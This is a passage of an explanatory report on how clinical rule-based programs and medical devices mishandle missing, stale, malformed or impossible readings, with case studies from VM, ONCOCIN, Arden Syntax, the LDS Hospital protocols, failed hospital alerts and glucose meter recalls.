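Of the four labels, only IMPOSSIBLE indicates a sensor problem, since a reading that is merely very high may be true. If the designer sets the impossible limit too close to the normal range, the program discards true readings from the sickest patients, and if the limit is too far out, the program accepts artifacts. It is hard to judge how well VM balanced these risks. The rules that Fagan and colleagues print in full concern the patient's condition and treatment, and the complete set appears in Fagan's 1980 dissertation. Neither of the two published accounts reports how many bad readings VM caught or how many good ones it discarded.

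The shifting limits also had a weakness, because VM inferred the stage of treatment largely from the measurements themselves. A sample of its output contains the line "SYSTEM ASSUMES PATIENT STARTING T-PIECE". (A T-piece is a tube that supplies oxygen to a patient who is breathing without the machine, usually as a trial.) Four of the rules for detecting a change of stage used respiration rate, according to the program's entry for that measurement. A wrong but credible respiration rate might therefore have led VM to infer the wrong stage and then apply the wrong limits to other measurements that were accurate.

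### How long VM trusted a value

A reading that passed the first step could still become stale. VM therefore classified its data by how they arrived and how long they stayed reliable.

| Kind of data | Examples | How it arrives | When VM relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | sex, type of surgery | once | until something replaces it |
| Continuous | heart rate, blood pressure | 6 to 20 times an hour | unless missing or artifactual |
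| Volunteered | temperature, blood gases | 2 to 10 times a day | for a limited time, which may depend on the situation |
| Deduced | hyperventilation, state of the circulation | whenever new data come in | as far as the data behind it are reliable |

The program also kept the time of each item's last update and, where one applied, a lifetime called GOOD-FOR. Fagan and colleagues explain that the lifetime could be a fixed number of minutes or could be set by a rule that took account of the circumstances. After the lifetime ran out, VM treated the value as unknown. Most tests in its rules could return TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN, and a single UNKNOWN stopped a rule from succeeding if the rule required all its conditions to hold.

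Fagan and colleagues print the program's entries for respiration rate and circulation after two hours of data from one patient. The respiration rate was good for 15 minutes and had last changed at minute 82, so it expired at minute 97. The rule that suggests a T-piece trial requires a stable circulation, no sign of inadequate breathing, an acceptable respiration rate, and more than 30 minutes in "assist" mode, in which the machine responds to the patient's own attempts to breathe. For two of these conditions, the entries give the following history:

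| Minutes | Circulation | Last respiration rate | "Respiration rate acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | stable | LOW, new | FALSE |
| 83–97 | not recorded as stable | LOW, still valid | FALSE |
| 99–110 | stable | expired | UNKNOWN |

From minute 99 the circulation was stable again, but the rule could not succeed because VM no longer had a usable respiration rate. If the last reading had been acceptable instead of low, and had no lifetime, the program could have suggested taking the patient off the machine based on a reading 17 minutes old.

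In the actual trace, the rule had already failed before the value expired, because LOW is below the acceptable range. VM made no suggestion at minute 90 because the patient's breathing was too slow, and none at minute 100 because the reading was too old. A clinician would see no suggestion in either case. VM's regular summaries listed only current conclusions and out-of-range measurements, so they would omit an expired value. Unless another rule reported an instrument fault, nothing would prompt anyone to check the sensor.

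Failing to fire was fairly safe for this rule, since the patient stayed on the ventilator a little longer. But the entry for respiration rate also lists a rule named THERAPY.T-V, which, judging by its name, moved patients from the T-piece back to the ventilator. If that rule also needed all its conditions to hold, an expired respiration rate would have stopped it from firing too, which would have been dangerous for a patient who was struggling to breathe.

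A fixed lifetime is also crude. VM relied fully on a respiration rate that was 14 minutes old but ignored one that was 16 minutes old. Fagan and colleagues call the method a first approximation to the intuition that confidence fades with time. VM inherited MYCIN's certainty factors, which could have represented a gradual decline, but its authors didn't use them. One explanation they offer is that an inference on the wards is worth making only if one strongly believes it.

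### Overlapping conditions and conditional advice

VM's developers built some protection against doubtful data into its rules by combining conditions that usually occur together. The rule for a stable circulation requires an acceptable heart rate, mean blood pressure and systolic pressure (the peak with each beat). It also requires that the pulse has not changed by 20 beats a minute, or the mean pressure by 15 units, within 15 minutes. A sudden artifact in the pressure would stop the program from calling the patient stable, even if every value was within limits. However, the patients usually had a catheter in an artery to measure blood pressure, so the mean and systolic pressures presumably came from the same line. A slow drift in that line could distort both without exceeding either limit on change.

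The program also handled missing facts by writing them into its advice as conditions. In the sample output, VM suggests considering a T-piece if the oxygen in the patient's blood is above a stated level, the patient is awake and triggering the ventilator, and the heart tracing is stable. The rule had already tested what it could, and the clinician at the bedside could check the rest. Unlike an unknown value inside a rule's premise, an unknown fact in the advice was visible to the person who had to act. The drawback, as Fagan and colleagues acknowledge, was that VM's information about the patient was less precise afterwards, because it received no report of what the clinician had found.

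### Results that arrived late

VM could not go back and revise its conclusions when a measurement arrived late. Laboratory analysis of a blood gas sample took 20 to 30 minutes, and in that time the patient might have moved to another stage of treatment. Suppose staff drew blood at 2:00, started a T-piece trial at 2:15 and received the result at 2:25. The result described the patient's condition on the ventilator, but the patient was now off it. To use the result properly, the program would have had to return to 2:00, insert it and reprocess everything measured since. Fagan and colleagues list the program's inability to do this as a limitation at the time.

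The way VM stored its history made the problem worse. It kept about an hour of raw measurements in memory, with the rest in secondary storage, but it kept its conclusions for the patient's whole stay. A conclusion based on a bad reading could therefore remain in working memory when the reading itself was no longer there. MYCIN's users could at least go back and change an earlier answer. VM could reason about time, which MYCIN could not, but it had no equivalent way to revise its earlier conclusions.

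### PUFF and the doctor's signature

PUFF diagnosed lung disease, mainly from the readings of a spirometer, an instrument that measures how much air a patient breathes in and out and how fast. According to *PUFF*, by Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, it was one of two medical programs in its field that had reached routine use by the end of the first decade of research. It did not need to interact directly with a doctor seeking advice.

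The hospital's later version, written in BASIC, took its data directly from the spirometer and printed an interpretation immediately. A physician reviewed and signed the report before it entered the patient's permanent record. *Other Representation Frameworks* notes that in most cases the physician made no additions or corrections.

That figure is encouraging evidence about the rules but weak evidence about the input. If a patient blew weakly because he misunderstood the instructions, the spirometer would record low flows, the program would interpret them, and the report might coherently describe diseased lungs. A reviewer who saw only the numbers and the interpretation would find that they agreed. Whoever watched the patient blow would be best placed to catch the error. PUFF's safeguard came after the rules had run rather than before, as in VM.

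### ONCOCIN and the typed blood count

ONCOCIN helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow treatment protocols, which were detailed plans for experimental chemotherapy. Doctors typed in the data themselves, as they had with MYCIN, but on a screen laid out like the paper form they already used. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes the screen showing the expected range for the item being filled in, but does not describe the program rejecting numbers outside that range, so the display may have been only a prompt. The screen also had columns for earlier visits, so the doctor could compare new figures with previous ones.

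Doctors could leave most fields blank, but not the white cell count, the platelet count or recent radiation treatment, because these largely determined what therapy was appropriate. It is sensible to require a value only where the advice depends heavily on it. The team had also learned that doctors would not tolerate much questioning. At first the program interrupted data entry whenever it needed an extra item. This annoyed the doctors, so the team moved such questions to a later part of the form and made them optional.

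ONCOCIN tried to fill the remaining gaps in a set order, which Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*. It first checked whether the value followed by definition from the treatment in progress. If not, it asked the doctor for laboratory data that the doctor was likely to know, and tried its rules for everything else. If these methods failed, it could use a default value or, as a last resort, ask the doctor.

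Defaults make a program more useful but slightly more dangerous. When a value was missing, ONCOCIN could supply a default and continue, whereas VM would leave the value unknown and draw no conclusion. The default rule that Shortliffe and colleagues print is fairly safe, because it calculates a reduced drug dose from the previous dose and the patient's blood counts, which the doctor had to enter. It does not fill in a missing blood count.

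A required field can still contain a wrong number. Chemotherapy can lower the white cell count, and ONCOCIN had rules that reduced the dose when the count was too low. Suppose a patient's count is 1,800 and the doctor transposes two digits and types 8,100. That count is within the normal range shown on the screen, so the program does not reduce the dose for a low count. The column for the last visit is the best protection against this error, but only if the doctor looks at it.

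The doctor could approve or change the recommended treatment, and the program recorded any change. The first version of ONCOCIN asked doctors to justify even slight changes to a dose, such as those made to suit the size of a pill. The team later set ranges within which the program accepted changes without a justification. This checked the doctor's departures from the advice and would not have revealed the mistyped count. A doctor who noticed that the dose was too high and lowered it might have had to explain why.

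### The record of harm

These programs had few opportunities to injure anyone through a bad measurement. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely in patient care. By late 1978 it had become a static system for demonstrations and student projects, partly because a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. VM's role is less clear. In the main text of their account, Fagan and colleagues describe its output going to research clinicians for evaluation, but in a diagram caption they describe its suggestions returning to the intensive care unit for clinicians to consider. In either case, VM's output could affect the ventilator only if a person acted on it.

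Of the four programs, PUFF and ONCOCIN were used in real care, PUFF routinely and ONCOCIN on a limited basis from May 1981. Both left the final decision to a physician, so none of the four could change a treatment by itself.

Fagan and colleagues don't describe any patient harmed by a misread sensor, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* doesn't describe any harmed by a mistyped value. This is only weak evidence that the programs were safe, because developers wrote these accounts to explain their designs, not to investigate incidents. The dangers of a silenced rule or a transposed blood count follow from how the programs worked, but these examples are hypothetical.

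The harm that Shortliffe and colleagues mention occurred without any program. They write that some cancer patients suffered undue side effects or received too little treatment because protocols left details undefined, or because doctors could not remember or find those details.

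## Missing and stale data

Anyone who writes a clinical rule has to choose what the program does when a value is missing, as the developers of VM and ONCOCIN did. An author who never considers this still makes the choice by default, because the program will do something when it reaches the missing value.

### Four ways to treat a blank

Take an invented drug-safety alert:

*If a doctor orders potassium tablets, and either blood potassium is above 5.0 or kidney function is below 30, show a warning.*

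Failing kidneys clear potassium poorly, and too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a healthy young adult has a result of about 90 or more. The patient's potassium is 4.6. Her most recent kidney test, last year, gave a result of 75, but her kidney function has since fallen to 20.

| How the program treats the blank | "Kidney function is below 30" | Warning |
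|---|---|---|
| As false | false | no |
| As normal (it fills in 90) | false | no |
| As the last known value (it uses 75) | false | no |
| As unknown | unknown | depends on the rest of the program |

Suppose the hospital instead words the rule so that the program approves the order only if potassium is 5.0 or lower and kidney function is at least 30. Treating the blank as false now cautiously blocks the order, while filling in 90 or 75 still lets it through. As with the oxygen rule, the effect of treating a blank as false depends on how the rule is worded. Filling in a normal value works only if the patient's kidney function is normal, and using her last value works only if it has not changed much since.

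Severity scores for intensive-care patients often treat missing measurements as normal. APACHE II, one of the best known, gives points for measurements far from normal. By the usual convention, a measurement that nobody took scores zero, the same as a normal one. A missing test is mildly reassuring, as with the Michigan sepsis tool, so the errors may be tolerable when a researcher compares large groups of patients. For a single patient, though, the convention can only err by making her look healthier than she is.

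The convention also assumes that a blank means nobody ordered the test. *Validation of Computerized Automatic Calculation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* evaluated a program that calculated a similar score, SOFA, from hospital records. The program sometimes produced no liver score although the record contained the liver data. A program that filled such gaps with normal values would score the liver as healthy even when the record contained an abnormal result.

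### True, false and unknown

Treating a blank as unknown requires a logic with three truth values: true, false and unknown. An AND is false if either part is false, and an OR is true if either part is true, even when the other part is unknown. Otherwise, an unknown part makes the whole unknown.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
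| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

| A | NOT A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| unknown | unknown |

For the patient with failing kidneys, "potassium is above 5.0" is false and "kidney function is below 30" is unknown, so the OR between them is unknown. "The doctor has ordered potassium tablets" is true, but true AND unknown is unknown, so the whole rule is unknown. If her potassium had been 5.6, the OR would have been true and the warning would have appeared even without a kidney result.

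The logic is correct so far, since "unknown" describes the situation accurately. But at the last step the program either shows a warning or doesn't. If it shows one only when the result is true, the doctor sees the same empty screen for an unknown result as for a patient with healthy kidneys.

Databases make the same conversion. *Ternary logic*, part of the manual for the commercial database Snowflake, explains that a query's WHERE clause, which selects records, treats an unknown result as false. If a hospital lists all patients with kidney function below 30, and then all patients with 30 or above, a patient with no recorded value appears on neither list.

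A rule can avoid this by warning that a value is missing. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* tested a rule of this kind in outpatient clinics. The rule ran 9,274 times after the clinics began showing its alerts to doctors. In 5.6% of those runs it gave an alert only for a missing laboratory value, in 6.0% only for an abnormal value, and in 0.2% for both. Warning about missing values therefore nearly doubled the number of alerts. Doctors abandoned 8.3% of the orders that triggered an alert, compared with 5.4% before they were shown the alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of orders abandoned is a poor measure of how well the missing-value alerts worked, because the sensible response to one is often to order the laboratory test and keep the prescription.

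### Null in Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax is a standard language for clinical rules, first published in 1992 and now maintained by the standards body HL7. It uses the three-valued tables above, with "null" in place of "unknown". HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2011) uses null to signify uncertainty. A null can mean that the database holds no value, but it also results from errors such as dividing by zero, so later steps cannot distinguish an unmeasured potassium level from a programming mistake.

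Arden avoids one problem with the oxygen rule, whose response to NaN depended on its wording. In Arden, "below 88%" and "not at least 88%" both give null when the reading is missing, so neither wording raises the oxygen.

The trap comes back once a rule has an ELSE branch, because Arden runs that branch whenever the condition is anything other than true. HL7 gives a pair of statements that look equivalent. Here they are with an allergy and a drug dose filled in:

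- If the patient is allergic, set the dose to 0, or else set it to 45.
- If the patient is not allergic, set the dose to 45, or else set it to 0.

When the allergy record is missing, the top version gives the drug and the bottom one withholds it. HL7 recommends checking whether a value exists before testing what it is. The language doesn't require this check, and an author who leaves it out will see no difference until a value is missing.

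A rule in Arden carries out its action only if its conclusion is true, so the potassium alert would end without a message. But under the specification, the "is in" operator always returns true when checking whether null is in a list. A rule that warns if the patient's drug is on a list of dangerous drugs could fire when the drug field is blank.

Arden also gives stored values a time, normally the medically relevant one, such as when a nurse drew the blood. A rule can then check that the latest potassium is no more than three days old. But the author has to write that check into each rule, whereas VM attached an expiry time to the measurement. One of HL7's examples tests only whether the latest potassium is above 5.0, so a high result from last year would pass if the query returned it.

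Even a careful author can lose track of the age of data, because Arden assigns no time to a result computed from two values with different times. Suppose a rule divides the oxygen pressure in a 2:00 blood sample by an oxygen setting charted at 2:20. A later check on the age of that ratio returns null, and the rule does not fire, although both numbers may be usable.

Filtering can make an old value look current. Some laboratory queries return both numbers and text comments, and HL7 shows how to keep only the numbers. For example, if the newest potassium entry is a comment that the sample was spoiled, the filter discards it and last week's result becomes the "latest" value.

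Version 2.9 of Arden Syntax added degrees of truth, which HL7's *Fuzzy Arden Syntax* describes as a way to represent imprecision. They may help with a slightly high potassium reading, but assigning a degree of truth still requires a measurement.

### Late entries in the HELP protocols

*Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) reports how often such problems led to wrong advice at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. The hospital was comparing two treatments for severe lung failure, and the doctors wanted both groups of patients to receive equally intensive care. Fourteen physicians and nurses agreed on a detailed protocol, drew it as about 25 pages of flow diagrams, and turned it into roughly 12,000 lines of code in HELP, the hospital's computer system.

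When a new oxygen measurement came in from a blood sample or a pulse oximeter, the bedside terminal displayed an instruction, such as to raise inspired oxygen from 50% to 60%. The invented oxygen rule would make the same change. Staff decided whether to follow each instruction.

The study covered 80 patients and 21,347 instructions between September 1987 and May 1991. Henderson and colleagues counted an instruction as incorrect if it differed from the paper protocol, whether or not it was bad for the patient.

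| | First 8 patients | Next 72 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,892 | 19,455 |
| Incorrect instructions | 540 (28.5%) | 1,399 (7.2%) |
| – from unrepresentative data | 141 | 813 |
| – from software errors | 136 | 154 |
| – from undefined protocol logic | 91 | 20 |
| – from an earlier, uncorrected error | not counted separately | 314 |
| – from other causes | 172 | 98 |

Data counted as "unrepresentative" if they were missing, late, wrongly entered, or accurate but short-lived. For example, suctioning a patient's airway can briefly lower oxygen saturation, and an instruction based on that dip would be out of date almost immediately. Staff were told to ignore such an instruction and run the protocol again once the patient had settled.

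After the first 8 patients, unrepresentative data accounted for 58% of the incorrect instructions and software errors for 11%. The true share for data is probably higher, because only the first wrong instruction from a bad entry counted as a data error. If a therapist charted a pressure of 5 when the ventilator was set to 25, any further wrong instructions before someone fixed the entry went into a separate category for earlier, uncorrected errors. Henderson and colleagues believed that most of the errors in that category began with bad data. If all of them did, the share for data would be 81%.

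Efforts to fix the faults also reduced software errors more than data problems. Software errors fell from 7.2% of all instructions to 0.8%, while data problems fell from 7.5% to 4.2%. Programmers can remove a bug permanently, but late entries recur whenever staff are busy. The hospital trained staff to enter data promptly, but the team expected training alone to have a limited effect because staff have to attend to a patient in trouble before entering data.

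Delayed entry was the main cause of unrepresentative data, and it often leaves no blank field for a program to detect. For example, a therapist might raise the oxygen from 50% to 60% and be called away before charting the change. When a blood result arrives, the program reads the charted setting of 50% and advises an increase to 60%. Three-valued logic can't detect the problem because every field contains a believable number.

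The study would also count a wrong instruction as correct if an oximeter gave a false reading that nobody noticed, because the paper protocol and the program would both lead to the same instruction.

For 12 of the patients, staff followed 2,278 of 2,337 correct instructions (97.5%) and 82 of 300 incorrect ones (27.3%). The authors did not think this showed blind obedience. Each step was small, an instruction could depart from the protocol and still be reasonable, and nobody reported a clinical error as a result of using the protocols. Twelve patients are too few to establish how far one can rely on staff to spot errors.

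Staff followed 15 of the 31 incorrect instructions to wait, but only 67 of the 269 incorrect instructions to change treatment. These counts come from subtracting the correct instructions from the totals in the published tables. The numbers are small, but mistaken advice to do nothing may be harder to notice, or at least easier to go along with.

Henderson and colleagues hoped that automatic data collection would reduce late and mistaken entries. Vawdrey, Gardner and colleagues later compared the settings therapists typed with those the ventilators transmitted, using 29,054 charting events from 678 patients (*Assessing Data Quality in Manual Entry of Ventilator Settings*, 2007). Agreement ranged from 75.9% for one alarm setting to 99.0% for PEEP, the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. Typed entries reached the computer 6.1 minutes late on average. Of 14,263 suggestions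 from ventilator protocols, 559 (3.9%) used at least one typed setting that did not match the ventilator's.

That is close to the earlier 4.2%, but Henderson and colleagues counted incorrect instructions, while Vawdrey and colleagues counted suggestions with a mismatched input, some of which might have been the same with the correct input.

*Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) found that automatic recording in an emergency department cut the delay for vital signs from 7.7 minutes to 0.6 and raised completeness from 95% to 98%. Hand charting can also be accurate. In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, the ventilator mode in the record matched the mode at the bedside in 105 of 110 checks. Automation's main benefit seems to be speed, but it may also put more fleeting values in the record, because a machine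 records the dip during suctioning that a therapist might have known to leave out.

### Alerts that stopped when a code changed

A value can also go missing because the program looks for it under the wrong name. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, so it kept looking for the old code.

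At first the fault had no apparent effect, because patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records and new patients would not have qualified for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that the number of alerts slowly fell. The fault was discovered in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating it. From the trend before and after the fault, the team estimated that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 alerts were missing. Because one patient can trigger many alerts, fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder. The study did not measure whether any of them were harmed.

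Three-valued logic would not have prevented this. The rule searched each patient's drug list for code 40 and, when it found none, returned "false" rather than "unknown". Programs commonly treat a drug that isn't on the list as one the patient does not take. Yet the same rule treated a missing thyroid test as a reason to fire. If the test's code had changed instead, the alert would have appeared for patients who had just been tested.

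Another alert at the hospital also failed. It recommended drugs such as aspirin to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. After a server restarted, a drug classification service began reporting that no drug belonged to the relevant class. The alert then appeared for patients who were already on aspirin, and fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of about 24,751. Users complained almost immediately, whereas the amiodarone fault, which suppressed alerts, had lasted more than three years.

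An alert can also fail because a value is missing from the rule itself. After the amiodarone discovery, Wright and colleagues plotted the activity of all 201 active alerts and found that one for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped firing for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should match. The program treated these empty conditions as false, which blocked an estimated 176,708 alerts.

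Other hospitals had the problem too. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. They were volunteers from a mailing list, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) also identified updates to code sets as one of the recurring causes across organizations and record systems.

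Defining a drug list by ingredient instead of by fixed codes ensures that new products are included automatically, but it can also add products that don't belong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes one organization's alert for smokers who were not taking anything to help them quit. The alert's list of quitting aids included varenicline, which was then sold as a tablet for that purpose. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook. At several organizations, timolol eye drops for glaucoma suppressed alerts recommending heart drugs of the same family.

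### Whether every combination needs its own rule

A bedside program may lose several values at once. Scarl argued in *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data* (1989) that rules cannot cope with this because there are too many combinations of working and failed sensors. The paper is about spacecraft, but the combinations multiply in the same way in any program with many inputs.

His example has four sensors, P, Q, R and S, that all measure the same thing. One rule checks that they agree, and four more identify a single faulty sensor. For instance, if P equals Q, Q equals R, and P differs from S, then S is faulty. Now suppose that P has stopped working and no rule that mentions P may fire. The program needs a replacement that compares only Q, R and S, and further replacements for every other combination of losses. Scarl counts 15 extra versions of the agreement rule and 7 of each fault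 rule:

1 + 4 + 15 + (4 × 7) = 48

The same count gives 2ⁿ + *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules for *n* sensors. Thirty sensors have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, patterns of present and missing readings, and would need about 17 billion rules.

VM received more than 30 measurements in each batch, but its developers did not need to write a billion rules, because most clinical rules use only a few measurements. The potassium alert uses two laboratory values, so it has four possible patterns of presence and absence, however many other sensors the hospital owns. Two hundred rules with three measurements each would have 1,600 patterns in all. Scarl's total grows so fast because every rule in his example compares all the sensors.

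With an "unknown" value, nobody has to write even those 1,600 versions, because the truth tables give each rule a result for every pattern. In the earlier two-out-of-three vote on saturation, pulse and breathing, if saturation is missing but the pulse and breathing are both fast, the result is true. If only the pulse is fast, the result is correctly unknown, because it depends on the missing saturation.

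Treating a comparison with a missing reading as "unknown" keeps it from being counted as agreement or disagreement, but does not always make good use of the remaining data. Suppose P has failed, Q and R both read 97, and S reads 84. A person would suspect S. Scarl's rule does not fire, however, because "P equals Q" and "P differs from S" are both unknown.

Scarl expected programmers to get around this by deleting every term that mentions the dead sensor, a method he called ad hoc. In this example, deleting the terms with P leaves "if Q equals R, then S is faulty", which would report S as faulty even when it also reads 97.

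A better rule would mark a sensor as suspect if it disagrees with at least two working sensors that agree with each other. It would cover all four sensors and any pattern of loss that leaves at least three. Scarl would probably call it a step towards his proposal, model-based reasoning, in which the program holds a description of the equipment, predicts what each sensor should read, and compares the predictions with whatever readings are available. He needs four descriptions instead of 48 rules. When data are missing, the method may fail to rule out a fault, but he argues that it will never dismiss a real one.

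That guarantee assumes an accurate model. Engineers have drawings of a spacecraft, but nobody has the equivalent for a patient, so the advantage would be smaller in clinical software. Part of Scarl's argument still holds there. Rule writers don't have to list every combination of losses, but they do have to work out which losses still leave enough evidence to act on, and word the rules accordingly.

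Scarl also said that the program must have some indication that data are missing, or it may draw wrong conclusions from obsolete readings. This applies to his method as much as to rules. When the therapist had changed the oxygen setting but not yet charted it, a model would have made the same error as the protocol, because the old number was still in the field.

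## Malformed and impossible values

Even when a reading arrives on time, a malformed or impossible value can cause a rule to give the wrong result. Several documented cases involve blood glucose meters, which people with diabetes use at home to decide whether they need sugar or insulin. A wrong number can lead them to take one when they need the other.

### Three meters that failed at 1,024

In March 2013, LifeScan recalled three related glucose meters, the OneTouch Verio IQ, Verio Pro and Verio Pro+. Meters sold in the United States report glucose in milligrams per deciliter of blood (mg/dL), and a person without diabetes usually has less than 100 after fasting. Above 600, the Verio meters should have shown a warning that glucose was extremely high. At 1,024 and above, each model failed differently.

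The Verio IQ blood glucose meter switched off when a test result was 1,024 mg/dL or higher. When the user turned it back on, it started in set-up mode and the user had to confirm the date and time, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *LifeScan, Inc., OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose Meter* (2013). If the next result was also that high, the meter shut down again.

The Verio Pro displayed and stored a result that was 1,024 mg/dL too low. For example, a true value of 1,064 would appear as 40, according to LifeScan's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2013). The Saudi Food and Drug Authority warned that the Verio Pro+, a model for hospitals and clinics, displayed the right warning but stored a falsely low number in its log.

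If a patient's true glucose is 1,074, the Verio Pro shows 1,074 − 1,024 = 50. A reading of 50 is dangerously low, and the usual response is to eat or drink something sugary. But this patient needs insulin and urgent medical care, and sugar would make matters worse. A true glucose of 1,124 would appear as 100 and cause no concern.

The constant error of 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, which suggests that the software kept only the last ten binary digits of each reading. Ten binary digits can represent every whole number from 0 to 1,023, but 1,074 needs eleven (10000110010). Without the first digit, 0000110010 remains, which is 50. In this kind of error, called *overflow*, a count returns to zero after its highest number, as a car's odometer does. Overflow would account for the error exactly, but this explanation is an inference, because FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose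 Monitoring System* (2013) gives the cause only as "software design".

If the inference is right, the Pro and the Pro+ may have differed only in the order of their steps. The Pro+ could have compared the full measurement with 600 and lost the eleventh digit only when it stored the result. The Pro could have lost the digit first and then compared 50 with 600. A plausibility check run after the digit was lost would not have caught the error, because 50 is a credible glucose reading.

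LifeScan told owners of the Verio Pro to stop using it immediately. Owners of the Verio IQ could keep using it until a replacement came, if they knew that an unexpected shutdown might mean an emergency. The different advice makes sense because a blank screen does not suggest that the patient needs sugar. The Pro+ was safe for anyone reading the screen, but a program that later read its log would find a low reading in place of a very high one.

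There is little evidence of harm. LifeScan (2013) had received one report of a serious adverse event involving a Verio Pro, outside the United States, and had not determined whether the meter was a cause. It knew of no injuries linked to the fault in the other two models and called the likelihood of such high glucose remote.

### Codes and words in place of numbers

Many meters display a word or a code when they cannot give a number. LifeScan's older SureStep glucose meter showed "HI" at 500 mg/dL or more. FDA (1998) announced a recall because some of these meters might show the error code "Er-1" instead. The agency had received reports of two deaths among people with very high glucose who repeatedly got the error message and delayed seeking care.

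A similar problem was reported in 2026 in meters from another company, Trividia Health. FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026) explains that the meters' E-5 code can mean either glucose above 600 mg/dL or a test strip error. A user may therefore dismiss an emergency as a bad strip, or treat high glucose when the true level is low. By January 2026, Trividia had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem, though these reports do not establish that the code caused them.

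Those users misread what was visibly a code, but software can turn a code into a number. If a programmer, wanting to tolerate stray characters, writes a conversion that strips out letters, "E-5" becomes −5, and a rule that recommends sugar when glucose is below 70 fires for a patient whose glucose may be above 600.

A reading of "HI" causes a different problem. Suppose a program averages a patient's last four readings and suggests more insulin if the average is above 250. The readings are 180, 240, HI and HI.

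| What the program does with "HI" | Average | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Converts it to 0 | 105 | none |
| Leaves it out | 210 | none |
| Counts it as 500 | 355 | more insulin |

When a patient's glucose is too high or too low for the sensor to measure, the sensor reports a word instead of a number. Software that discards these words loses the most important readings, and it loses more of them the more often the patient's glucose goes out of range.

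"HI" means that glucose is at least 500, so it is not really a missing value. The true average must therefore be at least 355, and "above 250" is true whatever the exact figures were. If the rule's threshold were 400, the right answer would be "unknown". A program can work this out only if it stores "at least 500" as a limit rather than as a single number. This method does not work for E-5, because the same code can mean either an emergency or a bad strip.

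### Readings in the wrong unit

Many countries report glucose in millimoles per liter (mmol/L). The figure in mg/dL is 18 times the figure in mmol/L, so 180 mg/dL is the same as 10.0 mmol/L (Rados, 2006, *Safety Alert on Blood Glucose Meters*).

FDA (2005) published a recall of Abbott glucose meters that could switch from mg/dL to mmol/L when the user set the clock, changed the battery or dropped the meter. An American user who overlooked the decimal point might read 10.0 mmol/L as 100 mg/dL and leave a high glucose untreated. FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. At least three companies reported the problem, according to Rados, and Abbott responded by locking the unit of measurement in new models. MDedge reported that LifeScan, another affected company, had received about 40 reports of adverse events worldwide, mostly temporary periods of low or high glucose.

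A range check catches only some of these errors. OneTouch's help page for the Verio IQ describes messages that appear when glucose is below 20 or above 600 mg/dL. Suppose a program expects mg/dL and accepts only numbers from 20 to 600, but the meter has switched to mmol/L. The program rejects a healthy patient's reading of 5 because it falls outside the range. But it accepts a reading of 25, which means 450 mg/dL, as a dangerously low 25 mg/dL, and recommends sugar to a patient who needs insulin.

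The reverse mistake, in which a program that expects mmol/L receives a value in mg/dL, is just as bad. The program would accept the equivalent range, 1.1 to 33.3, and reject a healthy 90 mg/dL. A dangerously low 30 mg/dL would pass as 30 mmol/L, which equals 540 mg/dL, and the program would recommend insulin. In both cases, the range check catches the error in most patients but misses it in some of those whom the wrong treatment would hurt most. Equipment that sends the unit with the number is safer, as long as the receiving program reads the unit.

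### Reject, clip, flag or ask again

When a plausibility check finds a value outside the allowed limits, the program can reject it, change it to the nearest limit (clipping), pass it on with a warning, or request another measurement.

A rejected value becomes a missing one. A limit set too close to the normal range also rejects true extremes, as with VM's IMPOSSIBLE bound. If 100,000 glucose readings include 20 that are truly above 600 and 30 that are above 600 only because of a fault, a check that rejects everything above 600 removes all 30 errors and only 20 of the 99,970 true readings, or 0.02%. But those 20 are all the true readings above 600.

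Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest allowed one, so a real measurement that is extremely high or low stays high or low. With an upper limit of 600, a glucose reading of 1,074 becomes 600, and the program still recommends insulin. But clipping can also turn an error code into a plausible measurement. The Nonin oximeter sends 127 when it has no reading. Clipping would change this to a saturation of 100%, so a patient whose finger clip had failed would appear to have a perfect oxygen level. Clipping also hides the error unless the program keeps the original number.

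A flag keeps the value and marks it as suspect, but it helps only if someone reads the warning and knows how to respond. In a closed loop, where nobody reads the warning, a flag has no effect unless another rule acts on it.

Repeating a measurement works well when the fault is temporary, such as sugar on the fingertip. OneTouch advises users who see the extreme-high warning to test again and to contact a health professional right away if it returns. But when the fault is systematic, a repeat test produces the same error. A Verio Pro user who doubted the 50 and tested again would probably have seen another low number and taken it as confirmation. Repeating a test also takes time, which the SureStep users with very high glucose did not have.

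### A dosing program that checks its input

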